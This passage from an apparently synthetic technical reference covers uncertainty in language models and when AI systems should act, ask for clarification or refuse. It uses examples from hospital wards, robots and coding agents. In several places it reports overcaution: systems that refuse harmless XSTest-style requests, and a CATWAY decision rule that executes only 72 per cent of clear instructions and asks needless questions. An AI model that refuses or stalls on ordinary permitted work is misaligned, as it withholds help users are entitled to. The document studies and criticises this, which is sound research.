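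## Telling an ambiguous input from a gap in the model's knowledge

An assistant's answers can vary between runs because the instruction has two readings, as with the nurse's "eight", or because the assistant has not learned an abbreviation such as "b.d." (twice a day). Researchers call uncertainty from the input "aleatoric" and uncertainty from the model "epistemic". Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* that a better model can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which also includes noise in the input.

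### Semantic entropy

Most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty produce a single number. One of the best known is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. The tester asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other, so "8 pm" and "eight this evening" count as one. If p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c, the semantic entropy in bits is

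H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, 1 when they split evenly between two meanings, and 2 when they split evenly among four.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice test. A very small model answered D, and its word probabilities suggested complete certainty. Over five runs, however, it answered D, A, B, D and C. Grouping identical answers gives shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and an entropy of 1.922 bits. This was above the chosen threshold of 1.343, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

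Word probabilities can also make a model look more uncertain than it is. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), these probabilities mix uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it. Semantic entropy removes the uncertainty about phrasing, but it still combines uncertainty in the input with uncertainty in the model.

### Why the answers alone cannot show the cause

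Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare the model's distribution of answers, p, with the true distribution, p\*. On the ward, p\* could be the share of nurses who mean each time when they say "eight". Total uncertainty is then the sum

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p).

The cross-entropy between the two distributions is the sum of H(p\*), which is the uncertainty in the input, and the KL divergence, which is the uncertainty in the model. Suppose half of the nurses mean evening and half mean morning.

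| Input | Assistant's answers | True distribution | Semantic entropy | From the input | From the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "at eight" | 8 pm 50%, 8 am 50% | 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| "b.d." | twice 50%, once 50% | 100%, 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| "at eight" | 8 pm 99%, 8 am 1% | 50%, 50% | 0.08 bits | 1 bit | 2.33 bits |

The assistants in the first two rows have the same semantic entropy, although the first matches the nurses perfectly and the second is wrong half the time. The third has almost no semantic entropy because it nearly always chooses the evening, so a tester relying on this measure would consider it the most reliable of the three.

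Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on a model's answers can tell an ambiguous input from a gap in the model's knowledge. Suppose there are K possible answers. Whatever distribution the model produces, the true distribution could be identical, in which case the model's uncertainty from lack of knowledge is zero. But the only correct answer could also be the one the model gives least often. That answer has a probability of at most 1/K, so the model's uncertainty from lack of knowledge is at least log K. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only those answers gives the same result.

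The problem disappears if every question has exactly one correct answer. H(p\*) is then zero, and the model's uncertainty is −log p(y\*), where y\* is the correct answer. High entropy in the model's answers means that no answer, including the correct one, has a high probability. Low entropy is less conclusive because a model can be consistently wrong, but such errors must be rare if the model performs well on average. This explains why semantic entropy works well on the ordinary quiz questions that researchers have mostly used to test it.

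### Tests on questions with several answers

To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known distribution of correct answers. They took questions from two existing datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and counted how often English Wikipedia supported each answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", there were 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the true distribution is 67 per cent Elsa and 33 per cent Anna. The new datasets are MAQA\*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA\*, with 2,553.

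The tests covered six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The score is the probability that a measure correctly picks which of two questions the model has more epistemic uncertainty about, so guessing scores 0.5. TriviaQA, the comparison dataset, has one stored answer per question.

| Measure of uncertainty | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
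| Probability of the answer's wording | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Small network reading the model's activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.91 on TriviaQA to 0.55 on MAQA\*. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many measures did worse than guessing, because a model that gave the same answer every time had missed the other answers.

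These results depend on an unusual definition of error. By that definition, a model that always answers "Anna" has a large error because it is far from the Wikipedia distribution, even though its answer is right. The Frozen question has one reading and two correct answers, so it isn't ambiguous in this reference's sense. Tomov and colleagues deliberately exclude ambiguity that a clarification could remove. Their proof still applies to the nurse's sentence, but the drop may be a different size there.

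Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Why Don't You Know?* by writing 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks details that the listener needs. Many of the questions with missing details are underspecified by the definition used here. Three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters correctly answered 64.7 to 69.0 per cent of the single-answer questions and 70.5 to 76.6 per cent of those with several answers. When details were missing, the models nearly always picked an interpretation and answered without asking for clarification.

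The best measure of uncertainty depended on the type of question. Methods that combine word probabilities with agreement between answers worked best when there was one correct answer. When there were several, word probabilities alone could do better, because measures of agreement count differences between correct answers as uncertainty. For incomplete questions, asking the model how confident it was worked well, especially with the larger models. A developer who chooses a measure by testing it on ordinary quiz questions may therefore choose the wrong one for a hospital ward.

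### Predicting errors on ambiguous questions

A developer may only want to know whether an answer is likely to be wrong. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested six measures for this purpose on three datasets. One AmbigQA question asks what it is called "when you mix up the letters of a word", which could be "dyslexia" or "anagram". A model that alternates between the two has high semantic entropy but makes no error, because the researchers accept either answer.

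They scored each measure by withholding the most uncertain answers first and observing how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. A score of 0 is no better than withholding answers at random, and 1 is perfect. They then trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and clear questions. One version chose between the predictors using the dataset's ambiguity label, and another weighted them by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the question was ambiguous. The results are for Qwen3-14B.

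| Dataset and measure | Measure alone | With the dataset's labels | With predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.22 lower on AmbigQA than on TriviaQA. AmbigQA is also a harder test, so ambiguity may not explain the whole gap. But Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that errors rose with semantic entropy on questions with little ambiguity, while on highly ambiguous questions errors barely changed as entropy rose. They cite a partly contrary 2025 finding by Yang and colleagues that entropy remained useful on questions with several answers, though the model in that experiment had to list all the answers at once.

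Knowing about ambiguity helped, but the results in the table make it unclear why. With semantic entropy, the classifier's predicted labels improved the score more than the labels they were meant to reproduce. The researchers suggest that a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. The classifier may also have picked up something else, such as the difficulty of the question. It was not very accurate, scoring about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

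How the researchers define an error also matters for safety. A model asked how many levels Pac-Man has may answer 256, the total, or 21, the number before the game stops getting harder. The predictor that used only semantic entropy estimated a 73.8 per cent chance of error. The one that also used predicted ambiguity estimated 0.0 per cent, which is reasonable under the lenient standard. On the ward, the same adjustment would rate "8 pm" as almost certainly acceptable and remove the warning that might have led the assistant to ask.

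### Comparing answers before and after clarification

A tester can get around Tomov and colleagues' proof by collecting more than the answers to the original question. In 2024, Hou and colleagues proposed generating several clarified versions of a question and asking the model each one. If C is the clarification, X the question and Y the answer, the total uncertainty divides into

H(Y | X) = E[H(Y | X, C)] + I(Y; C | X).

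The first term on the right is the average entropy that remains after clarification, which reflects the model's lack of knowledge. The second is the entropy that clarification removes, which reflects ambiguity.

Suppose the assistant splits evenly between 8 pm and 8 am for "at eight", but always answers correctly once the instruction says "this evening" or "tomorrow morning". The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, so all the uncertainty came from the ambiguous input. If the assistant instead splits evenly between two meanings of "b.d.", specifying the time of the dose leaves the entropy at 1 bit, so all the uncertainty came from a gap in the model's knowledge.

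Walha and colleagues refined semantic entropy by treating similar answers, such as "extremely high" and "somewhat high", as partly the same. They tested how well both versions distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones, using 200 questions from AmbigQA. The original version scored 53 per cent with one model and 46 per cent with another, where guessing would give 50. The refined version scored 69 and 60 per cent. On artificial instructions, the refined version scored about 86 per cent with both models.

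GPT-4o wrote the clarifications, so the method depends on how well that model lists the possible readings, and language models often do this badly. If the list for the nurse's instruction contains only "eight this evening", the assistant will answer "8 pm" every time and the method will find no uncertainty of either kind.

### Whether ambiguity depends on the model

A question can have two readings even if the model knows only one. *What Is a Clarification?* gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. The paper defines a question's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers a particular model can give. This question's world ambiguity is two, but its model ambiguity is one for a model that knows only the 2016 film.

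The paper argues that a model's response should depend on how many correct answers it can give. It should abstain if it has none, answer if it has one, and ask which meaning is intended if it has two or more. To estimate this number, the researchers ask the model six times to list every plausible answer. The model then writes a clearer question for each answer and responds to it ten times. An answer counts if it is the most common response and appears at least six times out of ten. On 100 carefully checked questions, this method recovered about two-thirds of the answers that GPT-5.5 could give. It can't detect a false belief that the model holds consistently, and it misses readings that the model recognises but can't answer.

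The older view treats ambiguity as a property of the input, so a test item has the same label for every system. The model-dependent view requires a new label for each model, and the two views can produce very different scores. Suppose a hospital's test suite has 12 ambiguous instructions. One assistant knows both readings of eight of them and asks about six, but guesses on the rest. A simpler assistant knows only the evening reading of all 12 and never asks.

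| | Correct if ambiguity belongs to the input | Correct if ambiguity depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that knows both readings of eight | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Assistant that knows one reading of each | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Under the model-dependent rule, the assistant that knows less gets a perfect score even though patients receive doses at the wrong time. The nurse's meaning doesn't change when the hospital installs a different model, so a safety test should use the input's label to decide whether a system passes. The model-dependent label still helps find the cause of a failure. The first assistant knew both readings of two instructions, so it should have asked about them, and its developers need to change when it asks. For the other four instructions, they first need to teach it the missing reading.

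Labels based on the input can be wrong. The researchers found AmbigQA questions with extra answers that are correct only if the question is changed. "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" has one answer, but the dataset adds another for the first woman to land one. Other items leave out valid readings. Such errors may have lowered the scores of every method tested on AmbigQA, including those that detect ambiguity correctly.

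### Ambiguity in a model's activations

A model may contain information about ambiguity that its answers don't reveal. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of three models as they processed questions. The probes distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 90.7 to 97.1 per cent accuracy, and sometimes a single neuron carried most of the signal. When the researchers altered these neurons, the models shifted from answering towards asking for clarification or declining to answer.

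However, the clear questions included rewrites of the ambiguous ones with added details, such as a date or place. Staliūnaitė and colleagues warn that the probes may have learned to detect these differences in wording. When they classified AmbigQA's original questions using activations from a model of the same family, the score was only 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that ambiguity is harder to recognise without a rewritten version to compare.

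*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* tries to use this information. The researchers took ambiguous sentences from AmbiEnt and their clearer rewrites, and averaged the differences between a model's activations for the two versions to get a direction along which they could push the activations. Pushing towards ambiguity had a weak effect on the model's judgements, though the effect was stronger on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones. It could also make a model report ambiguity where there was none. When asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, one model called the question slightly ambiguous and invented a successor.

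The researchers then developed DART, extra training that discourages changes to the activations outside the ambiguity directions. They measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 80 per cent. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, with confidence calculated from the probabilities of the words in its answer.

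| Method | Calibration error (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 |
| Pushing the activations towards ambiguity | 0.458 |
| Ordinary extra training | 0.127 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Ordinary training accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement, and the ambiguity directions add the rest. The researchers did not separate ambiguity from difficulty or general uncertainty, so they caution that these directions may not represent ambiguity specifically.

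The benefit was smaller when the model had to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Stated confidence was much worse calibrated to begin with, and the gains varied between models and tests. Even good calibration wouldn't show whether the assistant had understood the nurse. The AmbigQA test checks answers against a list that covers several readings, so an assistant tested this way could be 95 per cent confident in "8 pm" and perfectly calibrated, even if half the nurses had meant the morning.

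## Systems that ask before they act, and how to score them

An assistant that finds two readings of a nurse's instruction, "Give the second dose at eight", can act on the more likely reading, give an answer for each, ask the nurse which she means, or decline and leave the dose to her. The best choice depends on how likely each reading is and how much harm a mistake would do.

### When a question is worth its cost

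A simple rule from decision theory is to ask when the expected loss from the best available action exceeds the loss from asking. Suppose the assistant is 98 per cent sure that the nurse means this evening, and that interrupting her causes a loss of 1 on some scale of harm. If the drug is a strong opioid and a dose at the wrong time causes a loss of 100, acting has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the assistant should ask. If the drug is a vitamin and the mistake causes a loss of 5, the expected loss is 0.1, so it should act.

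When a request has two possible readings, and the penalty is q for asking and L for acting on the wrong reading, the assistant should ask whenever its probability for the likelier reading is below 1 − q/L. This threshold is 99 per cent for the opioid and 80 per cent for the vitamin, so if a developer sets the same threshold for every drug, the assistant will ask too often about some and too rarely about others.

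The rule assumes that the assistant will act correctly once the user replies. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of instructions to robots, adds the expected loss from mistakes made after the reply. If the assistant mishears 2 per cent of replies and then schedules the opioid for the wrong time, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3, which is worse than acting on the original guess. The rule also needs an accurate probability, because an overconfident assistant will underestimate the expected loss from acting and act when it should ask.

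### Conformal prediction for robots

Some robot systems ask whenever more than one action remains plausible, without calculating losses. KnowNo (Ren et al., 2023) popularized this approach. A language model proposes several actions for an instruction and assigns each a probability. The system discards the unlikely ones, acts if exactly one is left, and otherwise asks for help.

KnowNo sets the cut-off by conformal prediction, which uses a set of calibration instructions whose right actions are known. In the standard version, each of the n calibration instructions gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. To include the right action at a rate of at least 1 − α, the developer sorts the scores and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that score is t, the system keeps every action a for which

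1 − p(a) ≤ t.

With 99 calibration instructions and a target of 90 per cent, t is the 90th smallest score. If t is 0.8, the system keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. An assistant that gives 70 per cent to 8 pm and 28 per cent to 8 am therefore keeps both and asks. If it gives them 98 and 2 per cent instead, it keeps only 8 pm and acts. The same rule applies whether the drug is an opioid or a vitamin.

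The guarantee holds only if the new instructions are exchangeable with the calibration ones, which roughly means that both come from the same source in no particular order. If a hospital calibrates a system on one ward, the guarantee doesn't apply on another ward where nurses speak differently.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over all instructions. If 6 per cent of the instructions on a ward are ambiguous, the assistant could misread all of them and still meet a 90 per cent guarantee, provided it handled the rest correctly.

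Finally, each calibration instruction needs a correct label. If annotators chose "8 pm" from the instruction alone, the guarantee covers the annotators' guesses, not what the nurses meant.

### Kitchen tasks and surgical commands

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tests KnowNo and two later conformal methods on 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks. Each pair has a clear version, such as pouring coffee into a ceramic mug, and an ambiguous one, such as pouring it into "a mug" when the kitchen has both a ceramic and a glass one. The robot should ask which mug to use, because only the user knows which they prefer. In 42 per cent of the pairs, the ambiguity is about preference in this way. In another 42.5 per cent, the robot should be able to resolve it with common sense, as when choosing an appliance for toasting bread. The remaining 15.5 per cent concern safety, such as choosing a microwave-safe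 plate.

The researchers used 100 tasks for calibration and 800 for testing, with four models from OpenAI and Meta that are now several generations old. Most combinations of method and model asked either almost never or almost always, whatever the type of task. The best combination kept more candidate actions for the ambiguous task than for its clear counterpart in only 44 per cent of pairs, according to the paper's results table. Telling the model to label its chosen action "certain" or "uncertain" usually gave more accurate predictions than the conformal methods did.

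Ivanova and colleagues also reran KnowNo on its own simpler tasks and got results consistent with the original. The robot had a success rate of 79 per cent and asked for help on 80 per cent of tasks. Only 170 of those 300 tasks are ambiguous, so it must have asked for help on more than half of the clear ones. A conformal method can therefore meet its guarantee about the right action while asking far more often than a user would tolerate.

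*Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) applies conformal prediction to spoken commands in the operating theatre. A surgeon who says "cut" names neither the tool nor the target, though the camera view may show both. The system describes the camera image, checks which visible tools can perform the action, and flags missing tools, invalid actions and unclear targets.

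It then compares the command with two calibration sets, one ambiguous and one not. For each set, it calculates

p = (calibration items at least as unusual as the new command + 1) / (all calibration items in the set + 1).

The robot treats a command as executable if p is above 0.1 for the unambiguous set and at most 0.1 for the ambiguous set. Otherwise, it asks the surgeon for help.

The researchers took 180 scenes from videos of gallbladder operations and tested the system on 60 commands that a person could resolve by looking at the image. The system resolved 35, judged 9 still ambiguous and marked 16 as uncertain. It would therefore have interrupted the surgeon unnecessarily over 25 of the 60 commands, or 42 per cent.

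The other 120 scenes, used for calibration, contained commands that were either clear from the start or impossible to resolve from the image. The 60 test commands were of a different kind, so the two groups aren't exchangeable and the conformal guarantee does not apply. Every test command could be resolved from the image, so the test also does not show how often the robot would cut when it should have asked.

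### Choosing between acting, asking and refusing

CATWAY lets a system refuse as well as ask or act, and derives the thresholds for choosing among these options from how serious each kind of error is. Derner sorts instructions into four conditions and assigns a loss to each possible response.

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
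| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The system estimates the probability of each condition, multiplies it by the losses in each row, and chooses the response with the lowest total. With these numbers, it executes an instruction only if

p(clear) > 5 p(ambiguous) + 2 p(infeasible) + 18 p(unsafe).

If the only doubt is whether an instruction is ambiguous, the robot must be more than 83 per cent sure that it is clear. If the doubt is about safety, it must be almost 95 per cent sure. An operator who wants different priorities can change the table without retraining anything.

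The system estimates the probabilities by having a language model classify the instruction ten times and then rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A statistical model fitted to 432 household instructions combines the answers. Derner then tested it unchanged on 441 other household instructions and on two new settings, an assembly cell and a delivery robot. For the new settings, he wrote each of 50 tasks in four versions, one for each condition, so that differences between conditions would not reflect differences between tasks. A fourth test used 198 smart-home navigation instructions written by other researchers.

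The table gives the average loss per instruction over six set-ups of three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4).

| Method | Household | New settings | Smart homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal rule | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Model chooses, knowing the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Model chooses, not knowing the losses | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

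CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the models, but the other methods executed so few that the difference could be due to chance. Outside the household, CATWAY did no better than the conformal rule, and its advantage over a model given the losses was statistically significant in only two of the six set-ups. It also needs eleven model calls per decision, compared with one for the plain prompt.

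CATWAY's losses were low, but it was also cautious. It executed 72 per cent of the clear household instructions, while the models executed 92 per cent when simply asked what to do. The loss table partly hides the effect of this caution because it assigns no loss to questions about ambiguous instructions. When Derner added a loss of 1 for every question and included the errors made after the reply, CATWAY's average household loss rose from 0.277 to 0.615, which was still lower than the loss for the plain prompts.

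A simpler version that used only the ten classifications shows how poorly calibration can transfer. If all ten are "clear", this version sets the probability of "clear" at (10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν) and that of each other condition at ν/(10 + 4ν), where ν is a fitted allowance for errors that the classifications don't reveal. Putting these into the inequality above gives 10 + ν > 25ν, so the robot acts only if ν is below 5/12, or about 0.417. The fitted value was 0.398 for GPT-6 Luna without reasoning and 0.447 for Gemma 4 without reasoning. When all ten classifications were "clear", the robot therefore always acted with Luna and never with Gemma.

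On household instructions, 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong, so its caution was reasonable. A measure such as semantic entropy would have shown no uncertainty in these cases because the votes agreed. In the new settings, all 42 of its unanimous "clear" votes were right, so every question in those cases was unnecessary. Adding the ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved this problem.

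The study has other weaknesses. Derner defined the 120 candidate versions of CATWAY, and the rule for choosing between them, after seeing test results. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the new tasks, one person checked the labels, and no robot carried out any of the instructions.

### Requests with a harmful reading

Some requests have both a harmless and a harmful reading. XSTest, a test set from 2023, contains safe questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A system that refuses to answer has followed an unlikely reading instead of the obvious one.

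Derner's losses can be applied to such requests by treating the harmful reading as unsafe and the harmless one as clear.

| Chance of the harmful reading | Loss if it acts | Loss if it asks | Loss if it refuses | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40 | 1.02 | 3.92 | Act |
| 10% | 2.00 | 1.10 | 3.60 | Ask |
| 70% | 14.00 | 1.70 | 1.20 | Refuse |

Refusal is best only when the chance of harm exceeds 60 per cent, because refusing a harmless request carries a loss of 4 and asking carries a loss of 1. Operators who fear the harm more would raise its loss above 20. The system would then ask more often but refuse no more often, because that loss doesn't affect the choice between asking and refusing.

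Asking a question is less useful for unsafe instructions than on the ward. The nurse has good reason to say truthfully which eight o'clock she meant, but someone who wants help with a crime will claim to have meant the harmless reading. The loss of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction accounts for this, since the person may insist and the robot may give way. In Derner's tests, a scripted user confirmed every unsafe instruction with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." CATWAY executed none of them, while a lower-compute version that makes two model calls executed one after the confirmation.

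### Coding agents and missing information

Coding agents are convenient for studying clarifying questions because a tester can remove a detail from a task, let the agent ask for it, and run the finished program. Most of these tasks are underspecified rather than ambiguous, as this reference uses those terms.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made three unclear versions of each of 750 programming problems by removing the goal or a technical condition, or by replacing a precise term with a vague one. In a separate check, GPT-4o solved 89.0 per cent of a set of tasks when they were clear and 8.9 per cent when they were unclear. The tests accept only the program the original author wanted, so a reasonable guess usually fails.

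The researchers then had eleven agents question a scripted user, and measured the share of the missing conditions each agent recovered and how many turns it took. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1 per cent in an average of 1.49 turns, and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93.0 per cent in 1.90. The average number of turns counts only the conditions an agent recovered, which makes agents that give up early look more efficient. Aider, a coding tool that ran on GPT-5, averaged 1.58 turns but recovered only 39.6 per cent of the conditions.

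To correct for this, Li and colleagues combine the two measures into

efficiency-adjusted recall = (1/m) Σ 1 / log₂(turn + 1),

where m is the number of missing conditions and the sum covers those that the agent recovered. A condition recovered in the first turn counts as 1, in the second as 0.63, in the third as 0.5, and never as 0. GPT5-Coder scores about 0.72 and Aider about 0.29.

None of these measures shows whether an agent asks only when a request is unclear. All 2,250 tasks are unclear, and the instructions encouraged the agents to ask, so an agent that asks about every request would not score any lower.

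Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined which questions help. They removed information from issues in SWE-bench Verified and had a separate model ask a simulated user questions before the coding agent began. They also trained a small model, CLARITI, rewarding it for questions that were relevant, varied, not already answered in the issue, and answerable by the user. The table gives results on 250 issues.

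| Who asks | Questions per issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full issue | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41 per cent fewer questions. It asked about the error itself more often, such as by requesting a screenshot of the faulty output, and error information was the category most strongly associated with success. When the researchers dropped the reward for answerable questions, the model still asked 2.5 questions per issue, but the agent solved only 24.4 per cent of issues, hardly more than with no questions. A question the user can't answer, such as "What is the middleware execution order?", takes up their time without helping the agent.

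Good answers to an agent's questions don't guarantee a good program. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building 480 whole projects from short, vague requests, with up to 16 questions allowed. GPT-5.5 recovered 73.7 per cent of the hidden requirements and passed 37.2 per cent of the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered fewer requirements, 69.6 per cent, but passed slightly more tests, 38.2 per cent. On a set of 50 projects, four of the six models did worse when given the vague request with every available answer attached than when given one complete, well-organised document. These models seem to have had trouble both obtaining the answers and using them.

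### Answering for several readings at once

A system can avoid the delay of asking a question by giving an answer for each reading. Saparina and Lapata trained their small model to do this in a fixed format that states each reading before its answer. If someone asks which other state ruled Silesia, the reply can name the state that ruled before Bohemia and the one that ruled after it. The user can then find the answer to the reading they meant and ignore the rest.

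Three annotators judged that 90.0 per cent of the stated readings matched the answers given with them for questions about a passage, and 91.7 per cent for database queries. On the passage questions, the model's answers were also closer to the stored answers than those of an earlier system that asks for clarification, scoring 83.0 for similarity against 75.1. However, the two systems used different underlying models, and the score does not include the effort of choosing from a list.

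That effort can be considerable, given how many spurious answers the model gave to clear questions. Saparina and Lapata argue that, where safety matters, extra readings are better than silently committing to one that may be wrong. This is reasonable for information, which the user can check before acting. But an assistant that schedules the dose for both 8 pm and 8 am has given the patient an extra dose. If it only displays the two times and waits for the nurse to choose, it is in effect asking a question.

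### How the measures compare

Testers score clarification in four main ways. They count the questions a system should have asked but did not, count its needless questions, judge whether its questions were useful, or check whether the task succeeded. Each measure can mislead when used alone. A system can avoid missed questions by always asking, or needless ones by never asking. Useful questions may still not lead to a correct result, as with the agents that recovered requirements but then failed to implement them. If testers check only whether the task succeeded, a lucky guess scores as well as a good question.

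In the ward's suite of 200 instructions, 12 are ambiguous. Suppose a selective assistant asks about 10 of these and 19 of the 188 clear ones. On the first two measures, it misses 17 per cent of the needed questions and asks a needless question on 10 per cent of the clear instructions. Because ambiguity is rare on the ward, 19 of its 29 questions are needless, even though both rates look respectable.

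We can combine the counts by assigning losses. The next table uses a loss of 1 for each question an assistant asks, and assumes that the assistant guesses wrongly on half of the ambiguous instructions it doesn't ask about and makes no other mistakes.

| Assistant | Questions | Misreadings | Total loss if a misreading costs 100 | Total loss if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 6 | 600 | 30 |
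| Selective | 29 | 1 | 129 | 34 |
| Always asks | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The selective assistant is best for the opioid, but for the vitamin the hospital would do slightly better with one that never asks. The mix of instructions matters too. In a balanced test with 100 ambiguous and 100 clear instructions, the selective assistant would have a loss of about 930 at the higher penalty, while the one that always asks would still have a loss of 200. A hospital that relied on this test would choose the assistant that interrupts nurses about every instruction. Derner similarly found that the change in mix between the household and the new settings was enough to raise the plain prompt's average loss by 0.13 to 0.28.

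A hospital should therefore report missed and needless questions separately, since other hospitals can then recalculate the loss for their own instructions and drugs.

### Simulated users who know the answer

Hardly any of these studies involved a live user. The tester usually chooses one intended meaning in advance, then either scripts the user's replies or has a language model generate them from that meaning. This makes the test repeatable, but the chosen meaning is still a gold label. If the simulated nurse always means this evening, an assistant that always schedules 8 pm will pass without asking anything.

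Simulated users also tend to be unusually well informed. In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the simulated user had the complete issue, and a question counted as answerable only if the issue contained the answer. A real person may know more or less than the issue says. The simulated user in ICAE-Bench can give only answers stored in advance, and about a fifth of GPT-5.5's questions matched none of them. Some of those questions may have been sensible but unanticipated.

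*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tests agents with users who don't know everything the task requires. In one example, customers' payments keep timing out, and the user asks for a program that retries each payment. The records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so the program would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, so asking the user would not reveal it, but an agent can find out by reading the records.

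The benchmark has 64 such tasks, each with five requirements, and the user's first instruction covers at most two of the five. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 64.1 per cent of the tasks when it received all the requirements and 10.9 per cent when it received only the first instruction. The eight strongest models lost between 53 and 67 percentage points when they received only that instruction. GPT-5.6-Sol reached only 29.7 per cent after four attempts, even though the user reported a problem, such as a double charge, after each failure.

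The researchers designed the tasks to have such gaps, so these losses don't show how often real users leave them. They also studied 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56 per cent of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred about half of the useful later additions from the project itself. A good test should therefore check whether a system looks in the records first and asks only about what they don't settle, as the ward's assistant should read the chart before it asks the nurse.

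A tester can make the test harder to pass by luck by running each ambiguous instruction twice, once with a simulated nurse who means this evening and once with one who means tomorrow morning. The assistant passes only if it schedules the right time in both runs. An assistant that always guesses 8 pm then fails, while one that asks and understands the reply passes. The tester can also add nurses who reply unhelpfully, such as by answering "yes" to "This evening or tomorrow morning?" An assistant that takes this "yes" to mean this evening is still guessing, even though it asked the right question. Derner notes that his scripted users never gave partial, wrong or ambiguous replies.

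## Weighing misreadings by the harm they cause: air traffic control

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft by voice radio, and both controllers and pilots restrict what they say to limit ambiguity. Some misreadings still occur, and their effects range from none to a collision. A test that counts every error equally can't show a developer whether a system's errors are harmless or dangerous.

### Fixed phrases, call signs and readback

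Pilots and controllers use standard phraseology, a restricted vocabulary in which each phrase should have one meaning. It also includes rules for numbers. According to *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026), a runway's name has no more than two digits and a wind direction always has three, which helps a listener split a run of spoken digits correctly. A call sign, such as "Lufthansa eight five", identifies the aircraft that an instruction is for.

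The pilot then gives a readback, repeating the key parts of the instruction so that the controller can check them. In one recording Chung analysed, a controller told an aircraft to descend to "flight level one one zero", or about 11,000 feet, and the pilot read back "one three zero". A controller who hears that reply knows the pilot has the wrong altitude. But readback works less well when both people hear the same words and understand them differently.

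### Two phrases that people misread

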